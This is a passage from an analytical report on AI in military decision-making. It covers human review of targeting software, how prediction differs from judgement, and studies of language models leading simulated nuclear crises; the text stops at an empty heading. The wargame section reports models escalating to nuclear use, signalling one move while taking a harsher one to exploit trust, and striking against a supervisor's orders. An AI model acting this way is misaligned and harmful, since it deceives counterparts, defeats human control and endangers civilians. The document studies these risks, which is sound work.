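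This crew needed to trust the machine's altitude readings more and their own expectations less, so a warning not to trust the machine would not have helped them. That doesn't mean Aegis should have decided alone. The aircraft had taken off from an airport that Iran's air force also used, was approaching a ship in battle, and did not answer radio warnings. A program with simple rules about threats might have fired too, and Patriot's software misclassified a friendly aircraft in 2003.

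### Could we strike, and should we?

Approving a target involves more than checking what it is. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) separates two questions that British targeting doctrine gives to different advisers. The legal adviser considers whether the armed forces could strike the target in compliance with international law, and the policy adviser considers whether they should strike it.

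Summers imagines a compound in a crowded area, where intelligence has found an enemy commander responsible for the deaths of many coalition soldiers. A strike would be lawful but might still be a bad idea, because it could anger a country whose support a peace settlement will need, divide the coalition, or turn local people against the forces that depend on them for intelligence.

In the strait, a launcher might be parked outside the home of the one enemy general who is secretly negotiating a ceasefire. The officer's software contains nothing about the negotiations, and only a few people in the capital know about them.

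Of the two questions, "could we?" is easier to answer properly at speed, because software can apply parts of the law as fixed limits. It can remove hospitals from a target list or flag any strike with a high estimate of civilian deaths. But the law also prohibits strikes whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and no formula can determine that. Summers fairly calls the legal framework relatively well defined, but a headquarters that tried to turn all of it into fixed limits would leave out this judgment, which is the hardest part.

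"Should we?" is difficult to ask about one target at a time, even without any hurry. Suppose each of 1,000 strikes has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a serious break with an ally. A policy adviser who looks at each strike separately will probably approve them all. If the risks are independent, though, the chance of at least one break is about 63 per cent:

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

The adviser therefore has to consider the whole list as well. That might take one long meeting instead of 1,000 short ones, so a fast campaign can still leave time for it. But the meeting's conclusions can be outdated by the afternoon if the ceasefire talks progress or the ally's parliament calls a vote.

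Neither question helps if the facts are wrong. Advisers who believed that the school in Minab was a military building could have answered yes to both.

### The hearing of September 2026

*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a notice from the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, announced a hearing in Congress on 16 September about what military AI means for human rights. The commission, which has one Democratic and one Republican co-chair, listed decision-support systems and autonomous targeting tools among the technologies changing how armed forces behave. It also raised the concern that people were losing meaningful control over life-and-death decisions.

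Five witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

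Three months earlier, one of those organisations, Human Rights Watch, had described the problem in a briefing for diplomats at United Nations talks. *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) said that armed forces were quickly adopting AI to choose targets, decide how to attack them and judge how much the likely civilian harm should count. If software estimates that harm, even the legal adviser's answer to "could we?" depends on a machine's output.

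Pentagon leaders describe the same systems very differently. In May, Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the House Armed Services Committee that Maven's engineers had worked alongside soldiers to build tools that "amplify human judgment". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones. According to a CNN story on his remarks, carried by KTVZ, the law makes commanders responsible for these decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the kill chain they may use AI.

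Hegseth and the witnesses could both be right. He was talking about who gives the approval, while they were asking whether the approval gives people control. Data on how often reviewers reject a recommendation, and how often they are right to, would help answer the witnesses' question. A low rejection rate alone wouldn't answer it, since it could mean either that the software is very good or that reviewers aren't checking its recommendations.

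### Can armed forces redesign the review?

Summers accepts that Western armed forces can't keep their present form of human oversight while using AI to pick targets at machine speed. He thinks they should redesign that oversight instead of abandoning it. In his view, allied governments should agree which judgements must stay human before they fully integrate the software, and should use the same technology to improve the oversight.

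Reviewers could spend more time on some targets than on others. If the ten reviewers spent two minutes on each of 850 straightforward targets, they would have nearly 37 minutes for each of the other 150. But if the targeting software chooses which targets are straightforward, the mistakes it is most confident about will get the two-minute check. It would be safer to give more time to targets with older intelligence, because the age of the intelligence doesn't depend on the software's confidence. That rule would have put the school in Minab in the group given more time.

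Participants in Holbrook's experiments recorded their own judgement before they saw the robot's, which is another common suggestion for reviewers, but they still usually changed it when the robot disagreed. Reviewers probably also need to see evidence they can check, and need a reason to change their minds other than the disagreement itself.

A headquarters could also test its reviewers by adding targets it knows are false. Airport security similarly tests screeners by occasionally projecting an image of a weapon onto the X-ray of a harmless bag. Adding 50 false targets to the daily 1,000 would shorten the review of each real one by only about 20 seconds. The test would show how many mistakes the reviewers catch and give them a reason to keep looking. The headquarters would have to be certain that no false target could reach a pilot.

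James Johnson, who studies AI and military strategy, recommends in an article for the European Leadership Network that people oversee and approve any decisions AI systems make. He also warns that people tend to treat machines as human-like and may rely on them instead of cross-checking carefully. If this warning is right, his recommendation needs tests of this kind, because otherwise nobody would know whether the approvals were worth anything.

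It might sometimes be better to give up individual review. Wood and colleagues mention a philosophical defence of deferring to decision-support systems under certain conditions. In the Pentagon's 2024 figures, human analysts identified objects correctly 84 per cent of the time. If a future system were right 95 per cent of the time on the same images, analysts who overruled it whenever they disagreed would bring accuracy back down to 84 per cent. In 2024 Maven was right about 60 per cent of the time, so deferring to it would have been a mistake.

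A commander who defers to the software on good evidence still decides which kinds of target to leave to it and under what conditions. Deferring this way is better than delegating quietly through reviewers who approve everything, because the commander has to examine the system and set limits on it.

### Is the decision shared?

Ingvild Bode, a professor of international relations at the University of Southern Denmark, argues that people and machines share agency, the ability to make choices and act, and that it arises from how they work together. She thinks it is too neat to assign each decision to either the person or the machine, as this report has done so far. Some arrangements leave more agency to the person than others.

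Bode is partly criticizing how armed forces plan for AI. British and American documents often divide work between people and machines according to what each does best, but she argues that handing work to a machine also creates new weaknesses, because people are poor at watching for rare faults. She warns that the human in the loop may become "ornamental", and that attention to the final approval distracts from earlier steps such as preparing the data.

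Suppose the cameras in the strait record 4,000 vehicles in a day, the software marks 40 as launchers, and the officer approves 36. She decided which of the 40 to spare, but she never saw the other 3,960 vehicles, and the engineers who trained the software had influenced which ones she would see. Asking whether she or the machine chose the 36 overlooks that the officer, the software and the engineers all had a part in the choice.

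One objection is that this has been true of weapons for a long time. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* traces the same shift back to the Norden bombsight of the Second World War, which helped bombardiers calculate when to release their bombs. In Vietnam, operators pointed a laser at the target and the bomb followed the laser. By the late 1990s, they only had to enter coordinates. Target-recognition software now under development would let them define a set of targets and an area, and leave the rest to the machine.

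Bombsights, lasers and coordinates help to hit something that a person has already picked out. Recognition software also works out which objects belong to the set of targets, which used to be the person's job. If people share agency with a bombsight, the idea of shared agency covers almost every modern weapon and can't show what is new about AI.

Bode's idea is most useful for finding where people still have influence. Kahn and colleagues think early reports about Lavender, which described Israeli officers having only seconds to judge each name, were probably wrong. They believe the program's use reflected the confidence level commanders had agreed to accept. If so, the most important human decision came before any officer looked at a name, because choosing that level largely settled how many people the program would mark and how many it would mark by mistake.

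## Can machines make strategic decisions if people must set the goals?

A commander who sets how confident a targeting program must be before it marks someone has to judge how bad marking the wrong person would be compared with missing a target, and data about the target can't settle that. Some scholars conclude that people will remain central to war however good machines become. Others think leaders could formally keep that role but lose much of it in practice.

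### Prediction and judgement

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, which roughly match the four steps of Boyd's loop. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a photograph shows a launcher or where the launcher will go next. Judgement means deciding how much each possible outcome is worth.

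The argument comes from economics. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more butter to go with it. Similarly, machine learning has made predictions cheaper to produce, so the demand for judgement should rise, because a prediction is useful only to someone who knows which outcomes they want.

The drone over the coast road shows how the two fit together. The 91 per cent threshold that came out of its designers' scores was one case of a general rule. If *p* is the probability that a truck is a launcher, *B* the gain from striking a launcher, and *C* the cost of striking anything else, the drone should fire when

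*p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

Software supplies *p*, but people have to supply *B* and *C*. Suppose the president's staff sets *B* at 1 and *C* at 4. The threshold is then 4/5, or 0.80, and the drone fires at a truck that its software rates at 0.90. The next day the neighbour agrees to peace talks, which a strike on a civilian truck could wreck, so the staff raises *C* to 19. The threshold is now 19/20, or 0.95, and the drone should hold fire on an identical truck, also rated at 0.90.

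If nobody gives the drones the new number, they keep firing. Out of 100 trucks rated at 0.90, they destroy about 90 launchers and 10 lorries. That is a gain of 50 by the old values (90 − 40) but a loss of 100 by the new ones (90 − 190), even though the predictions were accurate. A lieutenant who hadn't heard about the talks would make the same mistake, but only on one stretch of road.

Whether a machine can take over a task depends, for Goldfarb and Lindsay, on how much good data there is and how hard the judgement is:

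| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgement** | Machines do well (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

If people can say in advance what to do in each situation, one judgement covers thousands of cases, and control moves to the top of the organisation. If they can't, more people lower down must make their own judgements. The strait fits neither pattern well. Officials in the capital know about the talks and the officer on the coast knows the road, so neither knows everything *C* depends on.

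Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that AI will make people more important in war, but the evidence from recent campaigns is less reassuring. Easier prediction increases the need for human judgement without increasing the supply. Maven lets a small staff process far more targets, which leaves less judgement for each one, and reviewers may have only minutes per target.

Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect enemies to change the problem once machines get good at solving it. In the strait, the launcher crews could lower *p* with camouflage. They could lower *B* by parking beside a clinic, so that even a correct strike kills patients, or raise *C* by driving the same model of lorry as the aid convoys. The last two methods exploit the attacker's values and would succeed even against perfect image recognition. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore think wars with AI could become longer and less decisive, whereas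 most writers expect them to speed up.

### Which wishes should the machine serve?

The two values of *C* also illustrate Payne's worry about the principal–agent problem. He sees danger in a gap between how a machine solves a problem that people have framed and how those people would solve it with its speed and brainpower. To close the gap, the machine has to serve what people want, which Payne points out could mean three different things.

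It could mean what they wanted at the outset, in which case *C* in the strait is still 4 and the drone fires. It could mean what they want now, in which case *C* is 19 and the drone holds fire. Or it could mean what the machine expects them to want later. If it forecasts that the talks will collapse within a week and that the president will then wish she had destroyed the launchers while they were in the open, the drone fires against her present wishes, supposedly for her own good.

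A drone that serves the president's original wishes is at least predictable, and anyone can check its behaviour against its orders. It is much harder to check whether a drone is serving her future wishes, because from the outside this looks the same as disobedience. The president keeps directing the war only if the machine follows her current wishes.

But her current wishes may not be definite enough to follow. Payne observes that leaders often discover their aims during the fighting, so on the first morning of the talks there may be no correct value of *C* to send. She might learn how much she would give up for peace only when the neighbour makes an offer.

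People also get by without settling such questions. Payne notes that the just-war tradition, the main Western body of thought about when and how to fight, combines weighing consequences with duties to each individual, and that nobody can apply both consistently. People in combat act without resolving this tension and often work out afterwards what was right. Rules of engagement written for a machine beforehand don't allow this. Political agreements can also depend on leaving such questions open. Three allies might agree to "restore safe passage" but fall out as soon as they have to assign a numerical value to a lorry driver's death.

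A language model would accept "restore safe passage" as an instruction. It would then have to settle the trade-offs itself as they arose, and the allies might never learn how it did so.

Could a machine predict the judgement too? A model that had read all the president's speeches and the minutes of her cabinet might estimate her value for *C* better than a colonel on the coast could. Part of *C* is a prediction anyway. The staff might have reached 19 by counting 4 for the civilians in the lorry, then adding a 30 per cent chance that the mistake would end the talks, multiplied by a value of 50 for peace:

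4 + 0.3 × 50 = 19

A machine could improve the 30 per cent. It could also guess at the 50, but it would be guessing what the president wants, and she could prove it wrong by changing her mind. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, expects the line between machine prediction and human judgement to become increasingly blurred. The larger risk may be that the president sees the model's estimate of what she wants before she has made up her mind and simply adopts it.

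### An oracle without groupthink

In 2018 Payne imagined a machine that would advise leaders as an "oracle". It would test accepted wisdom, reject pet theories and find an enemy's key weaknesses. It would also be free of groupthink, bureaucratic politics and excessive optimism, though he expected it to have considerable shortcomings for a long time.

Using a program in strategic decisions is attractive because it has no career to protect, whereas a minister who disagrees with the rest of the cabinet risks being left out of the next meeting.

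Salisbury (2021), in *Warbots*, a review of Payne's book *I, Warbot*, describes VRYAN, a Cold War KGB computer model that used more than 40,000 measurements and was meant to warn of an American nuclear strike. Salisbury thinks its conclusions probably didn't bring the world to the brink of nuclear war, but she takes it as a warning about leaders who rely on a system without understanding how it reaches its results. The fear of an attack came from the people who built VRYAN, and they designed it to look for signs of one.

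Bureaucratic politics could also return when leaders choose which machine's assessment to trust. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, point out that the United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of them protective of their independence. Each is likely to use AI in its own way, so a president in a crisis might receive several conflicting machine assessments. She would have to choose between them, probably with the help of the officials who had commissioned them.

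Language models weaken the idea further, because rewording a question can change their answers. An official who wanted a particular recommendation could try different wordings until the oracle gave it. A staff could remedy this fairly easily by putting the same question to several models in several wordings and showing the leader how far the answers differ. That would make the oracle more useful, though the leader might get a range of answers instead of one.

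### The case against machine strategists

Johnson denies that AI can effectively or reliably support people in understanding a strategic situation, let alone replace them. He bases this on orientation, the second step of Boyd's loop. For Boyd, people orient themselves by drawing on their culture, inheritance and earlier experience, not only by processing data, and their orientation shapes what they notice. Johnson thinks that machines lack this background, and that they do badly in war because the enemy reacts to whatever they do.

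Hunter and Bowen (2023) argue in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* that machine learning relies on inductive logic while command in war needs abductive logic, and that no amount of data or computing power can turn one into the other.

Induction means drawing a general conclusion from many cases. If launchers have used the coast road on eight of the past nine nights, they will probably use it tonight. Abduction means looking for the best explanation of something surprising. Suppose on the tenth night no launchers come, the radars are off and the fuel trucks are driving inland. The enemy might be withdrawing before the talks, preparing an ambush, or short of fuel. The record of past nights is little help in choosing between these explanations, and a general who picks the wrong one could lose the convoy.

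Salisbury's objection concerns creativity. Following Payne, who draws on Margaret Boden's work, she distinguishes three kinds: exploring a known set of possibilities, combining existing ideas in new ways, and transforming the set of possibilities itself. She credits machines only with exploration. She writes that they can't transfer a skill from one task to another, so a chess program would be useless at Go. She concludes that armed forces should use AI in tactics and not in strategy. Payne had come to a similar view by then, and wrote that "warbots will make incredible combatants, but limited strategists".

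### How the technical objections have aged

Several of these claims describe the systems of their time. Salisbury says that programs for chess and Go won by probing every possible outcome. That was already wrong for Go, which has far too many possible positions for such a search, as Payne had noted in 2018. The claim that skills don't transfer fits AlphaGo but not a language model, which can summarise an intelligence report, write software and draft a plan. Ge and colleagues found that training in mathematics also seems to carry over to how models choose between gambles.

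The creativity objection has also weakened. By 2026, AI systems had solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Those solutions are hard to describe as products of a search through possibilities that people had already laid out.

Hunter and Bowen's argument is more philosophical, but it has a similar problem. A language model given the facts about the tenth night will propose the withdrawal, the ambush and the fuel shortage as explanations, and identify what further evidence would distinguish them. Hunter and Bowen could reply that this only imitates abduction, but a general needs good explanations, and people can test whether the model's are good. Learning from examples also doesn't limit a system to reasoning by example, any more than it limits a child who has learned to speak by listening. In their notes, Hunter and Bowen describe general AI as existing only in science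 fiction, with no known research that could lead to it. Few people who work with current models would be so categorical.

Erskine and Miller say that language models simply predict the next symbol and do not seek the truth. This description leaves out the later stages of training, in which developers reward correct answers.

Other objections have held up better. Hunter and Bowen mention in a note that Goldfarb and Lindsay doubted the value of the simulated dogfights as evidence, because the program had become so used to complex threats that a simpler one fooled it. Strategists constantly face that danger, since an intelligent enemy will look for whatever the machine has not encountered.

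Developers also lack clear feedback for training a program in strategy. A mathematical proof is right or wrong, and a game of Go has a winner, so developers can reward success millions of times. But wars are rare and all different, and historians still argue about which strategies were wise. A program can practise in simulated wars, but what it learns there may not work in a real one.

The strongest objection concerns the setting of goals rather than the machines' ability. With a perfect predictor, the president could know how likely the talks were to succeed and how many people would die under each choice, but she would still have to decide what peace was worth. The sceptics were probably wrong about how much strategic work machines could do once somebody has set the aim, but they have a much better case that setting it is a different kind of task.

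Johnson also disagrees with Salisbury's advice to limit AI to tactics. He argues that this limit would do little to contain AI's strategic effects, because tactical decisions have strategic consequences.

### Influence without authority

A machine could shape strategy without anyone giving it a decision to make. *AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) uses a mathematical model of organisations to show how. The model defines a strategy as the smallest set of choices that can best guide all the others. A strategist announces those choices, and managers then make their own. Each manager gains from choosing what suits the circumstances and from matching what the other managers do.

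A simplified version works like this. An admiral has to send convoys through either the northern or the southern channel. Choosing the safer channel is worth 3, and choosing the one that the air force is covering is worth 2. The admiral thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the southern channel is safer, but the planning program has recommended the northern one. If *q* is the probability that the air force follows the program, the two options are worth:

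North: 0.4 × 3 + 2*q*

South: 0.6 × 3 + 2(1 − *q*)

North is the better choice when *q* is above 0.65. So if the admiral is fairly sure that the air force will follow the program, he follows it too, even though it has no authority over him and he thinks it is probably wrong. The air force may be reasoning the same way about the navy.

Gans finds that the more credible a strategist is, the less formal control it needs. He assumes that AI will be most credible where data are plentiful, so it would need the least formal control there. His paper is a thought experiment about organisations in general, and it assumes a future AI well beyond the systems of early 2025. But it suggests that a rule confining AI to an advisory role would be a weak safeguard, because advice works much like an order if every ministry expects the others to act on it.

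### The decision to go to war

Most writing on military AI is about how armed forces fight. Erskine and Miller study the earlier decision about whether to fight, and see two ways AI could enter it. A state could set up automated defences, for example against cyberattacks, whose response amounts to starting a war. Or leaders could make the decision themselves, using a machine's predictions and recommendations.

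They made this argument in *AI and the Decision to Go to War* (2024), calling the development inevitable and likely to come soon. In 2026 they still call it "imminent and inevitable", but admit that it remains speculative. Their evidence is mostly indirect. AI already helps collect and analyse the intelligence that leaders read. Contractors have reportedly tested systems that predict acts of aggression, including one for Taliban attacks. Since late 2024, the makers of leading language models have offered them to American defence agencies, in some cases explicitly for strategic planning.

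This doesn't show that any government has asked a machine whether to go to war. But a machine could affect that decision without being asked. Suppose the president would strike first only if she thought it more likely than not that the neighbour was about to mine the strait. An intelligence program that wrongly raised the estimated probability from 40 to 60 per cent would change her decision, and the error might be in a source several reports removed from the one she reads.

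Governments have been most cautious about nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Joe Biden of the United States and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that people should control any decision to use these weapons. Erskine and Miller welcome such promises but doubt that they are enough. In the United States the president alone can order a nuclear strike. If most of what the president knows in a crisis comes from AI systems, the president could formally make the decision but do little more than approve an output that nobody in the room can check.

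They also think that language models make this worse by sounding human. A leader may take fluent advice for the product of careful moral thought and feel less responsible for acting on it. This worry doesn't depend on their low opinion of the models' abilities, since better advice would be even more tempting to obey.

Scholars in the collection their article introduces disagree about how such systems would affect leaders. Neil Renic fears that relying on them will stop leaders from developing moral and political wisdom, including a sense of the tragedy in decisions about war. Karina Vold sees possible benefits, since a system could reduce a confusing set of options to a few, help commanders picture a situation, and make up for their tiredness. They could both be right about different leaders, because a president with thirty years' experience of crises has less to lose from using such a system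 than one who has always relied on it.

### Do officers trust AI with strategy?

Officers prepare the options that political leaders choose from, so their attitudes affect how much machine advice reaches those leaders. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reports an experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train many future generals and admirals. Each officer read about an AI-enhanced technology and rated their trust in it from one to five. Four groups each read about a different combination of use (tactical or strategic decisions) and oversight (human or machine). A fifth group's version specified neither.

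Compared with this fifth group, trust was 18.8 per cent lower when AI made strategic decisions under machine oversight, and still 10.5 per cent lower when it helped with them under human oversight. The officers supported AI for tactical decisions under machine oversight more than they trusted it, and Lushenko suggests they may feel obliged to accept it. More educated officers trusted the technology less.

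*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a second survey at the same colleges, also from October 2023, on what would make officers trust AI more. Each officer saw nine scenarios that varied nine features of a new technology, such as its precision, its purpose and who regulated it. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, which appears to describe the same survey, reports nearly 100 usable responses and more than 800 ratings.

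On a scale from 0 to 1, the officers' average trust was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. The difference is real but modest, about 3.7 against 3.4 on the original five-point scale. Trust also fell when people operated the technology entirely by hand, so more human control did not always mean more trust. Civilian deaths mattered far more, and trust dropped to 0.47 in scenarios with the highest civilian toll. Whether China or Russia had adopted the technology made no clear difference, which is surprising given how often governments cite their rivals as a reason to hurry.

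Lushenko presents these results as evidence about strategic decision-making, but the scenarios don't really test that. Officers imagined a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology against an enemy of similar strength, and read about features such as the platform that carried it and how many soldiers it saved. An officer could trust such a system to find tanks and still not want it involved in a decision to start a war. Lushenko accepts that others may doubt whether the attitudes carry over from one level of war to another, and suggests new scenarios about deterrence or ending a war. The officers answered about a year before Claude became part of Maven, when few of them can have worked with a language model on military tasks.

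## How do language models behave as leaders in simulated crises?

The officers in Lushenko's surveys judged a technology they had to imagine. Other researchers have tested language models directly in simulated crises, giving each model a country to lead and recording its decisions.

### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five language models lead invented countries in a wargame. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions were more common than escalation. It also describes a 2025 follow-up with twelve newer models, in which nuclear strikes occurred even against a supervisor's orders.

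Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave national security experts and language models the same simulated crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options, and reported that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" than the experts'. The models' choices also shifted with details of the scenario. None of the 2026 experiments below had human players, so this older study is still the best comparison with people, although its models are now several generations old.

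*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examined what the models would attack. Across 90 simulated crises, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 all ordered strikes on civilian objects. Llama averaged about 3.5 such strikes per crisis and Gemini 0.9.

### How Payne's game works

Payne built a longer and more demanding game for *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026. Its two nuclear powers, Alpha and Beta, loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has 1,944 warheads and 16 army divisions, while Beta has 347 warheads and 140 divisions. Alpha therefore has a reason to use nuclear weapons early, and Beta has a reason to keep the war conventional.

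GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the two leaders. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Payne used seven scenarios, including a test of an alliance, a race for minerals and a threat to overthrow the government.

On each turn, a model first assesses the situation and how far it can trust its opponent. It then forecasts the opponent's next action. Finally, it publicly signals what it intends to do and privately chooses its actual action, which may differ. Both sides go through these steps at the same time, and neither sees the other's signal or action until the turn is over.

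The models choose from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Payne gave them descriptions of the options in words but hid his numerical scale, which runs from −95 to 1,000, with all-out conventional war at 100 and a single tactical nuclear strike (one on a military target) at 450.

The side that picks the higher rung gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points wins the game. Any action at the nuclear signalling level or above carries a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident, which moves the action up by one to three rungs. Only the side that had the accident learns that the escalation was accidental.

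### What the three models did

Each model played a side 14 times, counting a game against its own copy twice. The wins in the table exclude games against a copy.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the rung for tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached the rung for threatening strategic strikes or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
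| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

On the lower rungs, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, but on the middle rungs they exceeded its signals 70 per cent of the time. Payne reads this as a deliberate strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), his plainer account of the study, quotes an explanation Claude generated, which states that a sudden escalation "exploits that miscalculation" by an opponent who expected restraint. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice, but the pattern in the actions is there either way.

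Gemini did what it signalled only half the time and described its unpredictability as a tool. Payne had told whichever model played Beta that the premier was unpredictable, which may have suggested the idea. He replies that each model played both sides and kept its own style on both.

GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. Without one, it reached the nuclear-use rung in one of its six appearances and lost every game against another model. With a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it reached that rung in all eight appearances and won six games. In one scenario, a mining concession goes to whichever state holds more territory on turn 15. GPT-5.2 was losing to Claude on that turn. It reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover", ordered a tactical nuclear strike, and won.

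GPT-5.2 was right within the game, where a nuclear strike on the last turn has almost no consequences for the attacker because nobody can retaliate afterward. A real government would have to live with the aftermath. Payne also admits that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, two of which threatened the state with destruction. The mining game is better evidence that the deadline itself mattered, because the state stood to lose only minerals. The results also show how testing can mislead, since anyone who had watched only the games without deadlines would have judged GPT-5.2 the safest of the three models.

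A side's action reached the top rung, all-out nuclear war, three times. Gemini chose it once, on turn 4 of a scenario in which Payne had told the models that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower rung, a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in the other, and the simulation's random accidents moved its action to the top. Payne writes in a few footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but he corrects this in the main text.

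Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The instructions invited a model to consider telling its opponent that an escalation was unintended, but no model ever did. Opponents tended to mistake the accidents for deliberate aggression.

### What does the 95 per cent figure count?

Most press accounts of the study cite a figure of 95 per cent, but they disagree on what it measures. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to nuclear signalling in the headline, but quotes Payne as saying that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of games. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* uses the second meaning, and also reports three strategic strikes in its headline without mentioning that two were accidents.

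Payne himself uses the 95 per cent figure in two ways. In one passage of *AI Arms and Influence*, it is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration". In another, it is the share with tactical nuclear use. These can both be true, since each could have happened in 20 of the 21 games, which is 95 per cent.

The second figure may still be too high. Payne counts a game as nuclear use if either side reached rung 450 or higher, but two of the higher rungs on the full ladder in his appendix are only threats. At 850 a state targets the enemy's cities and demands surrender, and at 950 it gives a last warning. According to the appendix, a state made such a threat three times in the tournament before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those threats came in three separate games and nobody used a nuclear weapon later in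 any of them, the count falls to 17 of 21. The share of games with actual nuclear use is therefore between 81 and 95 per cent. The shares for each model in the table may be too high for the same reason.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a different error in issue 446 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2026). He wrote that the models used nuclear weapons more often and earlier than humans "in the same scenarios", but no human played Payne's scenarios. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that record isn't comparable either, because Payne's game rewards players for using them.

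### Why did no model ever concede?

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender. In roughly 650 choices, no model picked any of them, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may have made surrender harder for the models to learn than escalation, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

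His rules offer a simpler explanation. Since territory goes to the side on the higher rung, a state that concedes loses more territory than one that stands still, and gets nothing in exchange. A game could end with a territorial victory, a surrender, an all-out nuclear attack by both sides or the last turn, but not with a settlement. Kennedy and Khrushchev ended the Cuban missile crisis partly by trading the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba for the later removal of American missiles from Turkey. Alpha and Beta could not make such a deal. Several briefings also warned that backing down would lose the leader allies or bring on further challenges.

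The models did not have the numbers on the ladder, but they could learn from how territory changed hands after every turn. To find out how much the rules contributed, researchers would have to rerun the game with a peace agreement that had value for both sides.

The rules can't fully explain the models' behaviour, though, because it varied so much under the same rules. When Claude played itself, one side won after seven turns by threatening strategic nuclear strikes. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game ran for the full 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling.

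### One model, several characters

Later tests put some of the same models in very different situations. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 short scenarios about nuclear policy. In about half of them, a state faces a crisis and the model recommends one of five options: not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers put real countries in the leading role and asked each model every question five times, shuffling the order of the options.

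Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers about crises, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats appeared in 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found the opposite for several models with a much harsher question. The model advises Alpha, which has nuclear weapons, in the last round of a contest with Beta, which has none and can't retaliate. Its instructions are to win, and they don't mention civilians. GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear strike in at least 93 per cent of runs, even when Alpha was far ahead and could have secured its win with a conventional attack.

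That makes three studies of GPT-5.2 with very different results:

| Test | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Payne's game without a deadline | 1 of 6 appearances |
| Payne's game with a deadline | 8 of 8 appearances |
| Jensen and colleagues' crisis questions | under 2% of answers |
| Touchent's last round | 93–100% of runs |

The rows aren't fully comparable, because a game gives a model many chances to escalate and a single question gives it only one. Payne's rows also count the highest threats as nuclear use. But differences this large come mainly from the situations. GPT-5.2 uses nuclear weapons when it has a clear instruction to win, no future to consider and no mention of the victims, so no single test can show how hawkish it is.

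A model can also give different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues got the same answer in all five runs on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. On 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this on 42 per cent of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 13 per cent. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model.

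The models' advice also varied by country. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. The researchers don't call this a bias, because states have different doctrines. A good adviser to Pakistan, which threatens early nuclear use to deter an invasion, might give different advice from a good adviser to India.

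Adding two sentences, one calling the threat existential and one raising the option of a strategic nuclear strike, had less effect. It increased nuclear choices significantly for three of the eight models, by at most 8 percentage points. In a game about sovereignty over Greenland, *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found that framing had a more general effect, with all eight of its models escalating more when the scenario centred on coercion. In one of those games, Mistral Large 3 reached the highest escalation score while telling few detectable lies, so an honesty check wouldn't have revealed the danger.

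### What changes when the model thinks in Japanese

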